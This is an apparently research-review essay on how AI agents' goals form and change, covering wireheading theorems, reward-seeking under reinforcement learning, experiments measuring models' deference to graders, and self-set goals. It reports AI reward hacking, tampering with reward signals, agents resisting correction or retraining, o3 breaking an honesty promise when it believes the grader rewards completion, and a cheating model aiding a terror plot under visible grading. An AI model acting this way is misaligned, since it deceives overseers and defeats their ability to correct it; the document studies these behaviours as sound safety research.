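An agent that has no reason to fake its observations might still replace its goal with an easier one. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess agent that types in its moves and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each. Its utility equals the latest reward. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that changes its utility function to always return 1. The agent then rates every position as perfect, and all it has left to do is stop anyone from changing the function back.

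Whether the agent types the command depends on how it evaluates the future. In the mathematical model, every action consists of something the agent does in the world and a choice of the utility function or policy it will have at the next step. Everitt and colleagues compare three agents:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it changes about itself.
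- A realistic agent also scores the future with its present utility function, and it correctly predicts how it would act after the change.

Suppose the chess agent earns an average reward of 0.5 per move while it tries to win, and would earn 0.1 if it stopped caring. With γ = 0.9, a constant reward of x per move has a discounted total of x / (1 − 0.9), or 10x. The table shows the value each agent would give to its two options.

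| Agent | Keeps its utility function | Sets its utility to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general theorem about each agent. For the hedonistic agent, setting its utility function to a constant 1 is always an optimal choice. Utility cannot exceed 1 at any step, so no plan can be worth more than 1 / (1 − γ), and the constant function reaches this limit immediately. The agent's later actions in the world don't affect its utility, except that it may need to survive to keep receiving it.

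The ignorant agent calculates the same value whether or not it modifies itself. It has no motive to change its goal or to avoid changing it, and could therefore ruin itself by accident.

The theorem about the realistic agent is the encouraging one. If the agent's first policy is optimal by its original utility function, then every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions by that function. Suppose the agent considers a new policy that would act worse than the original after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation at least a small probability, so the new policy has a lower expected value than the original, and an agent that chooses optimally won't adopt it. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The guarantee covers only the situations the agent gets into, so a policy it adopts might still behave badly in situations that its own choices prevent.

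Hibbard had already proved a weaker result, that an agent keeps its utility function if it changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop this condition and show that even a realistic agent that breaks ties at random will make only harmless changes.

The theorem still rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that the agent plans perfectly and knows what every modification would do to it, and that nobody else can alter its utility function. It also assumes that the agent's utility and its beliefs about the world depend on what it does and observes, but not on the modifications themselves. For the result to be good for people as well as for the agent's goal, the original utility function must also capture what the designers want. The model lets the agent make any modification at any time, which looks unrealistic but doesn't weaken the result, because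 an agent with fewer opportunities would have even less scope to go wrong.

The theorem also doesn't solve the delusion box problem. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the chess agent's original utility function is the reward it receives, a realistic agent won't set its utility to 1, but it may reprogram the chess software to give it high rewards for losing. Because the agent evaluates the future with its present goal, it has reason not to edit that goal, but it may still tamper with the readings if the goal is about them.

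A realistic agent that protects its goal will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its utility function. If its utility function is meant to change as it learns, it will want to stop learning. It may also remove its tendency to explore, because trying uncertain actions usually lowers the utility it expects. Muraven wanted the feedback in his agent to be resistant to change. A realistic agent would provide this resistance without any special lock, but it would resist repairs as much as sabotage.

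### Four kinds of goal change

These theorems are about changes that an agent chooses. An agent's goals can also change as a side effect of learning. Herd and colleagues distinguish four kinds of goal change, two by drift and two by deliberate editing.

| Kind of change | How it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift | Learning changes what the agent values | A person who needs money to buy things comes to value money itself |
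| Representation drift | Learning changes how the agent understands the world, and so what its goal covers | A person decides that cows count as pets and should have the same protection |
| Motivation hacking | The agent edits what it values | The chess agent sets its utility to 1 |
| Representation hacking | The agent edits its picture of the world | An agent that values fluffy rabbits simulates them instead of caring for real ones |

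Herd and colleagues argue that designers can probably eliminate some of these changes, but that each remedy makes another kind more likely. If so, no design would be safe from all four kinds. Their argument is strongest for the two kinds of drift.

Motivation drift happens because things that regularly lead to reward become rewarding themselves. A robot that always passes a red sign just before the door may come to value the sign. Designers can prevent this by fixing the final goal and letting nothing else acquire value. The agent then has to work out each time how an action would lead to that goal.

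An agent's behavior depends on what its final goal means to it, and learning can change that meaning. Suppose designers tell an agent to make diamonds, which they define as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. If the agent later learns about quarks and deeper layers of physics, its new picture of the world may contain nothing that clearly matches the definition. A goal like human happiness is much more vulnerable to this problem. An agent might start by making people happy in ordinary ways and later conclude that forcing heroin on them fits the definition better.

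People have some protection against this because their values spread. Herd and colleagues mention a Christian who loses their faith but still wants to help the poor. They first helped the poor to follow God's word, but over the years they came to value helping for its own sake.

The conflict seems real because the same mechanism produces both the drift and the protection. When a means acquires its own value, it can keep that value after the goal it served is gone. This is a fault if the agent understood the goal correctly, but it is a safeguard if the agent has begun to misread it. Designers could try to prevent the drift and keep the protection by fixing the goal and making the agent check its interpretation with people. Herd and colleagues think this would help but not solve the problem, because the agent also has to interpret an instruction such as "check with me before you do anything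 I might not like".

### The cost of thinking everything through

The remedy for motivation hacking is the same as in the theorem about realistic agents. The agent predicts what an action would do to the world and evaluates the result with its present goals. Herd and colleagues illustrate this with an implant that would keep a person in constant ecstasy, with pauses just long enough to meet their physical needs. Someone who adds up future pleasure would accept the implant, but someone who considers what would become of their present goals would refuse, because they would stop pursuing them.

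In people, the second way of deciding isn't fully reliable. Most people have found new pleasures before, so the idea of a new pleasure attracts them. When they imagine life with the implant, it appeals to them partly because they already value new pleasures. An agent whose values spread by association would have the same weakness. The mechanism that protects it from representation drift would therefore make motivation hacking more tempting. It would also make representation hacking more tempting, since value can spread from real rabbits to simulated ones that resemble them.

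A fixed goal and full prediction avoid these temptations but require a great deal of computation. An agent has to choose what to think about as well as what to do, and Herd and colleagues doubt that it would have enough computation to evaluate every line of thought by predicting its effects on the world. Suppose an agent is choosing among 10 lines of thought and evaluates each by looking five steps ahead, with 10 possible actions at each step. It has to examine 10 × 10⁵, or a million, possible futures before choosing a line of thought. Examining those futures is itself thinking, so the agent would need some quicker way to decide which of them to examine.

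People seem to discard most options without working out the consequences, because they have learned which situations and ideas tend to lead to good results. An agent that did the same would probably outperform one that worked out the consequences of every option, so developers have a reason to build it.

Herd and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent selects its thoughts by learned value but evaluates every action with full prediction. That would stop it from editing its goal on impulse, but may not stop subtler forms of self-deception. If thoughts about success have been rewarded in the past, the agent may dwell on signs that the parcel has arrived and neglect signs that it hasn't. Its model of the world would gradually become too favourable, and it would then use that inaccurate model to predict the results of its actions. Herd and colleagues warn more generally that an agent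 can change its picture of the world by directing its own attention.

Their claim about remedies is therefore partly right. Letting values spread protects against representation drift but makes the other three kinds of change more likely. Fixing the goal protects against those three but makes representation drift more likely. However, the resources needed for full prediction don't themselves change the goal, and they become a danger only if they lead developers or the agent to take shortcuts. Preventing representation hacking also requires defining the goal so that a simulation can't satisfy it, which adds little to a job that is already very hard. Herd and colleagues did not test any of this in an artificial agent. They reason mostly from human psychology and say that more specific designs could change the conclusion.

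### Present goals and the real world

A goal-following agent is safe from wireheading on two conditions. It must judge possible futures by its current goal, and it must apply that goal to the world it predicts, not to the readings it predicts.

The delivery robot must judge the future by its present goal, and it must apply that goal to the predicted position of the parcel rather than to predicted sensor readings. If it used whatever goal it would have by then, it could adopt the goal of leaving the parcel in the corridor and count itself successful at once. If it applied its present goal to readings, it could reset its distance gauge from 5 to 0 and register five squares of progress. A robot that meets both conditions predicts that the parcel will still be five squares from the door after either change, so it counts neither as progress.

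Goal progress can therefore motivate an agent without giving it a reason to fake that progress, as long as the agent calculates progress from where it expects the parcel to be. The gauge is then only evidence about the parcel's position. The robot has a reason to keep the gauge accurate, because a faulty one would make its plans worse.

The conditions don't guarantee that the goal is good, and an agent that meets them would defend a mistaken goal as firmly as a correct one. They also don't stop the goal's meaning from drifting as the agent learns. The theorem about realistic agents avoids this problem by defining utility directly on the record of actions and observations, whose meaning doesn't change. But a practical agent has to express its goal in concepts it has learned. Designers can impose the conditions directly only if they write the goal and the planning method themselves. If they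 instead train an agent on rewards for success, they have to test whether it learned to pursue the success or the reward.

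## What agents trained on success come to pursue

The delivery robot's training record fits both a desire for deliveries and a desire for points, and a more realistic set-up adds other possible goals. Suppose the door has a red sign on it, and a camera above the door awards the point when it detects the parcel on the mat. After 100,000 successful runs, the robot might also be pursuing a positive reading from the camera, or the red sign.

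The four goals come apart only when something changes. The table assumes that each trick takes less work than a delivery.

| What the robot pursues | Someone moves the red sign | A photograph would fool the camera | A loose wire would add points directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel at the door | Delivers | Delivers | Delivers |
| The camera's approval | Delivers | Uses the photograph | Delivers |
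| Points | Delivers | Uses the photograph | Uses the wire |
| The red sign | Goes to the sign | Delivers | Delivers |

More training of the same kind doesn't rule out any of the four goals. All four predict exactly the runs the designers saw, so by Bayes' rule those runs don't change the odds between them. If the designers first thought the parcel goal was three times as likely as the red-sign goal, they should still think so after 100,000 runs.

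Real systems have gone wrong this way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead, and a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray.

If the record fits several goals equally well, an agent's inclinations before training matter a lot. A model of training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers how readily a way of thinking arises and how far the behaviour it produces leads training to keep it. The model combines these two influences much as Bayes' rule does. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explores the first influence and describes a rich-get-richer effect.

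There are more possibilities for what language models come to pursue. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, considers a hypothetical system that can do a research engineer's job. It might pursue the goals in its written specification, the goals its developers had in mind, or a distorted version of either. It might pursue high scores, or something that usually helped it score well, such as knowledge or power. It might also pursue different goals in different situations. Kokotajlo gives arguments for each possibility and says he is extremely uncertain.

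### The argument that reward won't become the goal

Alex Turner, who wrote the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, thinks the counter is an unlikely thing for the robot to want. His argument has three main premises:

1. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, which doesn't by itself make the agent want reward.
2. Training can strengthen a desire for reward only if that desire is already helping to produce the agent's actions. Early on, the agent is more likely to be responding to simpler things, such as parcels and doors.
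3. By the time the agent understands how to seize the reward, it has other goals and judges the plan by them. It can foresee that unearned reward would change those goals, so it stays away.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, that a model can reliably earn reward without having any concept of it. Even Højmark and colleagues, who think many models do seek reward, accept this.

The second has some experimental support. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports on small language models that learned a puzzle game in which a player must sometimes abandon a familiar action. When the example games rarely included such a switch, reinforcement learning failed to discover it and made it even rarer. But with four to eight times as much training, models learned a switch they had missed before. One would expect roughly this result from the larger number of attempts. A behaviour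 that occurs once in 10,000 attempts has a 39 percent chance of occurring at least once in 5,000 attempts, and a 98 percent chance in 40,000.

So the second premise weakens as training increases, and it is weaker still for language models, which learn about graders and rewards from text before they receive any reward. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding about Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor anything the model wrote mentioned grading.

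The third premise resembles the theorem that realistic agents protect their present goals when they can foresee a change to them. But those agents control their own modifications. In training, developers choose the tasks and adjust the network after each batch, so an agent can protect its goals only by working out how its current actions will shape it later. Such reasoning has begun to appear. In *Misaligned!*, thezvi passes on a report from the evaluation company Apollo Research that in one or two runs per thousand, GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, considers how training might reinforce what it is about to do.

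Human behavior also supports Turner's view, since most people don't want a wire in their brain's reward circuits. Kokotajlo also counts this as evidence against reward-seeking, and suggests that drug addicts are perhaps the closest human parallel to it. One reply is that human brains do much more than learn from reward, so people's lack of interest in such a wire is weak evidence about a system trained very heavily on reward. I think that reply is fair, but it only removes an argument against reward-seeking and doesn't show that such a system would seek reward.

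### The argument that training favours reward-seeking

Kokotajlo sets out the opposite case. If a capable agent knows how its training works and pursues something other than a high score, that other goal will sooner or later lower its score. Training then adjusts the agent towards whatever would have scored better. An agent that simply tries to score well never loses points this way, so with enough training, the agent should end up trying to score well.

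How much training is enough depends on how often the two come apart. In a simple model where each way of behaving spreads in proportion to its advantage,

odds after training = odds before × e^(kΔ),

where Δ is the extra reward that reward-seeking earns per task and k is the amount of training. Suppose reward-seeking starts at odds of 1 to 1,000. If it earns one extra point on 2 percent of tasks, it reaches even odds when k is about 345. If it does so on 20 percent of tasks, 35 is enough. If the grader always rewards exactly what the developers want, Δ is 0 and reward-seeking never gains at all.

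Kokotajlo accepts that a sufficiently accurate grader might remove the conflict, but the faulty tests that coding agents exploit suggest that developers are some way from having one. Even a perfect grader might not be enough, because a trait can spread without increasing reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a simulated trait became more common only because it tended to accompany actions that scored well. Both a habit of thinking about the grader and a concern for the user could spread this way.

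The simple model leaves out a lot, but calculations like this have some predictive power. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes predictions of how behaviours would change during reinforcement learning, based on how common they were beforehand and how much advantage the reward gave them. A related equation, with its one constant fitted on a single run, predicted the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

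The variety of training environments may also affect what agents pursue. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits spread. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Similarly, in a toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

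Training in more environments can favor reward-seeking over local habits, such as "go to the red sign". Suppose each of 1,000 training steps multiplies the weight of whatever strategies work on that task by 1.01, and reward-seeking starts with a thousandth of the weight of each local habit. In a single environment, all 1,000 steps reinforce both strategies, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. With ten environments, only 100 steps reinforce each local habit, and its weight grows by a factor of 2.7. All 1,000 still reinforce reward-seeking, whose weight grows by a factor of about 21,000 and ends up nearly eight times that of any local habit.

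This argument works only if practice in one environment carries over to the others. It also applies to any general strategy, and a reader of the toy model pointed out that arithmetic generalises well too. "Do what the user wants" is just as general as "do what the grader rewards". Variety therefore helps explain why an agent might lose its narrow habits, but whether it follows the user or the grader still depends on the tasks where the two conflict.

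Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should find several related motives about as plausible. Kokotajlo describes an agent with one of these motives, which does whatever training would have reinforced, whether or not training is still going on. The difference matters a lot for an AI working alone, because an agent that wants actual reward has nothing to work for once the rewards stop, whereas Kokotajlo's agent keeps behaving as before, with the same faults.

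### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To find out which motive a model has, a researcher has to test it in cases where what the grader rewards differs from what someone else wants. Højmark and colleagues did this by changing what models believed. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

They began with harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. For each belief they had a language model write about 4,600 invented documents, including news articles and company memos, and then trained the model under test on them. One copy learned that the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single ones. Another learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is the gap between the two copies:

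gap = rate of double quotes in the first copy − rate in the second.

(For most comparisons the team converted the rates to log-odds, so that a rate already near 0 or 100 percent could still register a change.)

The documents must give the grader and users opposing preferences. In earlier trials they described only one party's preference, and models inferred that everyone else shared it, so a model that switched to double quotes might have been trying to please users. The team didn't simply state the preferences in the prompt because models tend to notice a test. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was shown an open conflict between grader and user, it treated the conflict as a test and sided with the user.

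To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please.

They then applied it to OpenAI's o3 at different stages of one long reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents set users, leadership and an invented European law against one another, with no grader involved, the gaps changed comparatively little. So the trend probably isn't just due to later versions absorbing the documents better.

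In another test, with higher stakes, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking that promise. According to the documents given to one copy, the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
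|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by almost 70 in the late version. The late version had already broken its promise about 87 percent of the time before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. It became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though its developers supposedly wanted the task finished.

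This is good evidence against a strong reading of Turner's claim, at least for heavily trained language models. It doesn't show that o3 wants reward for its own sake. A model might follow the grader to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding retraining, and the method can't distinguish between these motives. The experiments also cover only coding tasks, and in some of them the models often failed to recall what they had learned from the documents.

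The effect may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Olmo may have had too little of the relevant training, or the wrong kind, but one failed replication isn't enough to tell which.

If a model does seek reward, the usual fix may not work. Developers normally add training examples in which the wrong goal leads to a low score, but a reward-seeker that correctly guesses the grader's preferences scores well on those too. Low rates of cheating are also ambiguous, because a reward-seeker that expects to be checked has reason not to cheat. This applies to the 0.8 percent rate that TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports for GPT-6.2 Astra.

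### How far learned cheating spreads

According to Højmark and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that training models on open reward hacking, such as cheating on coding tests, made them behave worse on unrelated prompts. On Højmark and colleagues' own measure, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

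A later Anthropic study found much narrower damage. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues (August 2026) trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The resulting model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated ingeniously on tests. It was no worse than the ordinary model on questions unrelated to hacking or grading, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would help with the plot if the researchers told it that someone was grading the task and made the grader clearly visible.

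One possible explanation is that the model understands cheating as part of passing its training, and so doesn't come to see itself as a villain. Another, from the blogger Nostalgebraist, separates reflexes from planned pursuit of a goal. A catchy writing style is a reflex and turns up everywhere, while an elaborate plan to break into a server serves a particular goal and so appears only where that goal is at stake. Both accounts fit what Qi and colleagues found. Both would be reassuring for ordinary use, but less so for an autonomous agent with a measured goal, since all its work may look like a graded task.

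Good behavior can also generalize beyond the situations a model was trained on. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction into a model's normal reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 separate tests, and hostile prompts changed its behavior less. Training on health conversations alone also reduced reward hacking in other areas.

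Other proposals accept that training will still produce some reward-seeking. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that a given shortcut is allowed, so that taking it is no longer disobedience. Højmark and colleagues regard it as a partial remedy. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests preparing a harmless form of reward-seeking in advance, so that flawed training reinforces that instead of something like a desire for power. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests giving the model the high scores it wants as long as nobody catches it acting dangerously, so that it has less to gain from working against its developers. This depends on the desire being easy to satisfy, because an agent that can never have enough reward would still have a motive to take more.

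### What holds a running agent to its goal

After training, a language-model agent usually receives no reward. It gets a goal in words, such as "find out why this program is slow", and may then work for hours. Nothing in the network registers a gain when the agent finds the cause. If the agent keeps working, it does so because training gave it a tendency to continue tasks described in its instructions.

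Training gives a model a character, among other things. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that a language model first learns to continue any text in the manner of its author, and so can play almost any role. Further training gets it to play one role, normally a helpful assistant, but it can still depart from that role. In 2024, one message led Microsoft's Copilot to call itself SupremacyAGI and demand worship. A year earlier, the new Bing chatbot grew steadily stranger during a two-hour conversation with a New York Times columnist and urged him to leave his wife.

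The same kind of slippage can happen while an agent is working, and is called goal drift. Over a long task, the agent's actions gradually stop serving the goal it started with. The instructions may still be in the agent's context, word for word, but by then they are a few lines among thousands about error messages and half-finished repairs. Other associations can compete with a stated goal even on a short task, as they did for the language model that kept fetching a useless key.

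If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its goal at each step and never recovers it, it has only a 37 percent chance of still pursuing the goal after 1,000 steps. If it also rereads its instructions from time to time, and this gives it a 5 percent chance per step of recovering from a lapse, it spends 98 percent of its time on the goal in the long run.

This is a practical argument for the regular checks in Muraven's design. A progress check can keep an agent on its goal without being a reward, because it reminds the agent of the goal and shows what remains to be done. But the agent has to compare its work with the original instructions. If it uses its own latest summary of them, any mistake in the summary becomes part of the goal. A check also fails if the agent has come to interpret the original instructions differently. One way to detect that is to give a fresh copy of the model the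 original goal and the current state of the work, and see whether it would take the same next step as the agent.

### Choosing a goal the model already understands

Seth Herd, who led the 2018 work on goal changes, suggested in 2024 that designers stop trying to create a goal through rewards. They could let a system learn about the world first and then choose one of its learned concepts as its goal.

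He compares this to teaching an alien about kindness. Someone could show it many kind acts and hope it learns the right lesson, but it might conclude that the lesson was about charity. If they could read its thoughts, they could wait until it was thinking about kindness and say "that one", though sharing a language with it would be better still.

Herd gives three examples of the approach. Steven Byrnes proposes finding the activity pattern that represents a concept in a reinforcement learning agent, then setting the part of the agent that judges plans to assign high value to that pattern. John Wentworth suggests looking for a general planning process inside a trained network and redirecting it to a chosen concept. The simplest version, for language-model agents, is to state the goal in words.

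Designers would no longer have to guess what an agent's rewards have trained it to pursue. They would find the delivery robot's concept of a parcel being at a door and make that the goal, regardless of the points it had earned. Finding the right concept is difficult, because methods for reading networks are imperfect and two concepts that look alike in testing may differ in a new situation. Herd also concedes that a concept's meaning can change as long as any part of the network keeps learning, which is the representation drift he described in 2018. Stating the goal in words doesn't remove the influence of reinforcement learning if the model reading the words has been through a great deal of it. Such a model may understand the goal and still not follow it, as the late version of o3 presumably did with its promise to be honest.

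His second proposal is to make the agent's central goal to follow its user's instructions as the user meant them, and to check when in doubt. He prefers this to a goal of human welfare because welfare is hard to define and a mistake could be permanent. A good employee whose boss wants a European division doesn't sign leases based on a guess, or switch off their phone to avoid hearing a change of plan. The agent's goal includes instructions it hasn't received yet, so "stop" is another instruction to follow. An agent whose central goal was human welfare, or delivering parcels, would have a reason to resist being stopped.

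Herd thinks this gives people time to correct a roughly right goal if AI improves gradually. In 2024 he estimated that language models understand what people mean with over 90 percent accuracy. At exactly 90 percent, an agent given ten separate instructions would get them all right only about a third of the time, so the checking matters a good deal.

There are serious objections. An agent that is already deceptive could obey while people watch and lie about its motives when asked. A very capable one might learn to influence its user to give easy instructions, much as the chess agent tampered with the evidence about its goal. Critics also doubt that obedience would make people wiser, because a user who wants flattering answers can get them from an obedient system. Herd worries most about power, because an AI that does what it is told will also obey a vicious owner. If many people have such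 an AI, he expects conflict between them.

The proposal also changes what progress means. The robot can measure its distance from a door, but an agent whose goal is to follow instructions has no fixed endpoint to measure against, since the next instruction may reverse the last. Following instructions is a maintenance goal, and each task is only a means to it. Progress on a task can still guide the agent's work, as long as it stops counting as progress when the user changes their mind.

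## Agents that choose their own goals

When nobody gives an instruction-following agent instructions, it can stop or choose its own goal. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) describes autotelic agents (from the Greek for "self" and "goal"), which set their own goals and reward themselves for achieving them. They are a good test of whether achieving goals can motivate an AI, because nobody else supplies the goal or the reward.

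### The trivial-goal argument

If attaining goals is the agent's only source of reward, there is a simple argument that it will choose badly:

1. The agent chooses its own goals.
2. Attaining a goal earns the same reward whatever the goal is.
3. The agent chooses the goals from which it expects the most reward.
4. So it chooses trivial goals.

Suppose the delivery robot can flip a light switch, which takes one step and never fails, or try to deliver a parcel, which takes 20 steps and succeeds 80 percent of the time. Flipping the switch repeatedly earns 1 attainment per step. Deliveries earn 0.8 / 20 = 0.04 per step, or 25 times less. Discounting widens the gap. With γ = 0.9, a lifetime of flipping the switch is worth 10 points and a lifetime of deliveries about 0.12.

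Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, built an agent that could have fallen into this trap. It acts in ScienceWorld, a simulated household described in text. Each of its goals is a phrase, and it gets an internal reward of 1 when that phrase appears in the description of the room. One valid goal is "the agent", which is always satisfied because the description always lists the agent. The basic version avoids the trap by drawing its goals at random from those it has come across. The system did better still when it favoured goals that it reached only some of the time.

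Premise 3 can hold even if an agent trained on reward doesn't want reward. If training rewards whatever part of the agent picks the goals, it will reinforce the choices that led to quick success.

Attainment can't determine which goals are worth having, because it is a match between the world and a goal that already exists. An agent whose goal is to cure a disease and an agent whose goal is to flip a switch each register one match when they succeed. A designer could make the cure worth 1,000 points and the switch worth nothing, but then the points, rather than attainment, would be ranking the goals. Muraven's agent already relies on a ranking of this kind.

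### Choosing goals that are easy to approach

Rewarding progress changes which goals the agent prefers without making those goals better. The agent now gains most from goals that start far away and are easy to approach. The robot earns 1 point per step for five steps by moving a parcel to its door five squares away. It could instead adopt the goal of counting to a million, with the distance measured as the numbers left to count. If it counts 1,000 numbers per step, it earns 1,000 points per step for 1,000 steps.

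A designer could put all goals on one scale by dividing each distance by its starting value. Every goal is then worth 1 point in total, and the light switch again scores higher, at 1 point per step compared with 0.2 for the parcel.

The designer also has to decide whether the change in distance counts as progress when the agent switches goals. Suppose a robot has just reached a door, so its distance is 0, and it adopts a new goal 50 squares away. If the change counts, the robot immediately loses 50 points. With γ = 0.9, walking to the new goal earns back only about 10, so the robot gets more reward by never adopting another distant goal. If the change doesn't count, each new goal gives the robot more distance to close, so it can drop any goal that becomes difficult and still earn points from the next one.

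### Models that set their own tasks

Developers already train language models on tasks that the models set themselves. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model both write programming puzzles and solve them, while a program that runs code checked the answers. Let s be the share of attempts that solve a task. The reward for setting the task is

0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise.

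Trivial and impossible tasks therefore get no reward. The formula gives the highest reward for tasks that the model can barely solve, although the paper describes it as favouring moderate difficulty. A task solved once in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, while one solved four times in eight gets 0.5. Two 7-billion-parameter models improved their average mathematics scores by 10.9 and 15.2 points without any outside tasks.

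Rewarding difficulty produces another kind of worthless task. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained one model to set theorems and another, the solver, to prove them, for much longer than earlier work had. When the setter's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, more than 80 percent of the new theorems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B". These theorems were long and convoluted and didn't help the solver.

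Bailey and colleagues prevented this by giving the task-setter an external purpose. It had to write each problem as a step towards a particular unsolved theorem from a fixed list of 3,323, and a third copy of the model scored the problem for relevance and clarity. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more theorems on the list than a model nearly 100 times its size could prove with four attempts at each.

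A task's difficulty is also a poor measure of what it teaches. *CompassPlay* (2026) therefore rewards a task if training on it would change the solver in the same direction as training on a set of reference problems. In coding experiments, this reward beat the *Absolute Zero* reward by 1.5 points on coding tests and 2.7 points on mathematics tests. But in a version for theorem proving, the reference was the same theorem that the task-setter was given as a starting point. By the 75th round, 96 percent of the tasks that qualified for a reward were near-copies of that theorem. Adding a novelty factor to the reward suppressed the copying.

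The problem gets worse when a model also judges its own success. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had a model write short programs and predict their output. In some runs, it earned reward for giving the same answer on repeated attempts, whether or not the answer was right. Agreement was easiest on ambiguous tasks, so bad tasks could still earn reward, and the model converged on consistent but wrong answers.

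A filter on the tasks prevented this by admitting only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the filter, accuracy rose from about 14 percent to between 67 and 71 percent, even when the model was rewarded only for agreeing with itself. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1 percent under every reward that Pu and colleagues tried, including one based on the true output. In a simpler programming language, where every program has one definite output, the reward based on the true output didn't cause a collapse.

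All of these systems work in areas where a computer can check the answer. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that without a measure of success, the tasks a model sets itself may swing between trivial and too hard, and that a model tends to keep setting the kinds of task it already knows.

### Choosing goals by learning progress

One reply to the trivial-goal argument rejects premise 3. The agent still rewards itself for attaining goals, but it chooses them by how much it is learning. Learning progress on a goal g is the improvement in the agent's success rate from further practice:

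learning progress = P(success on g after practice) − P(success on g now).

The agent can't observe its future success rate, so most systems use its recent improvement as an estimate. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) uses the absolute value of that improvement, so the agent also returns to goals it is starting to forget. The table gives invented figures for the kinds of goal in the paper's experiment.

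| Goal | Earlier success rate | Present success rate | Absolute learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Grow a plant | 20% | 50% | 0.3 |
| Grow a lion with no water available | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Grow a herbivore, a skill the agent is losing | 90% | 70% | 0.2 |

The agent has no reason to practise trivial or impossible goals, but success rates are hard to estimate when there are thousands of goals. Gaven and colleagues trained a copy of the agent's language model to predict success from the wording of a goal, so that practice on one goal also updates the estimates for similar goals. Learning progress is the gap between the copy's current prediction and the prediction of an older saved version. The agent picks goals with probability proportional to this gap, and picks some at random to find new possibilities.

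They tested the method in a text world with 25,000 goals, of which 80 percent were impossible and only 0.1 percent involved growing a carnivore, the hardest kind. Over 500,000 episodes, the agent reached a success rate of at least 90 percent in every category, and it was the only one to do so without human help in sorting the goals. An agent that tracked each goal separately never learned to grow carnivores reliably. An agent that used experts' groupings of the goals, with the impossible ones set apart, learned faster than both of the other agents.

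Learning progress solves the problem of trivial goals in this setting, although Gaven and colleagues used a small language model and advise against generalising the results to the real world. *OMNI* (2023) points out, however, that endless variations on an uninteresting task can distract an agent motivated by learning progress. *OMNI* therefore uses a language model to predict which tasks people would find interesting, and multiplies the chance of choosing a boring one by 0.001.

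A more basic problem is that learning progress falls to zero once the agent has mastered a goal. A delivery robot motivated only by learning progress would have no reason to make deliveries once it could make them without fail. The measure is therefore a poor guide to what an agent should do with its skills, though it works well for choosing what to practise.

The absolute value of learning progress could also go wrong as a reward for an agent that plans ahead. The agent could let a skill slip from 90 to 60 percent and then relearn it, earning 0.3 for the loss and another 0.3 for the gain. With the plain difference, the loss and the gain cancel, as they do for a robot that steps away from the door and back. Gaven and colleagues avoid this problem because their agent uses learning progress to select goals and isn't trained to increase it.

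### Ranking goals by a separate motivation system

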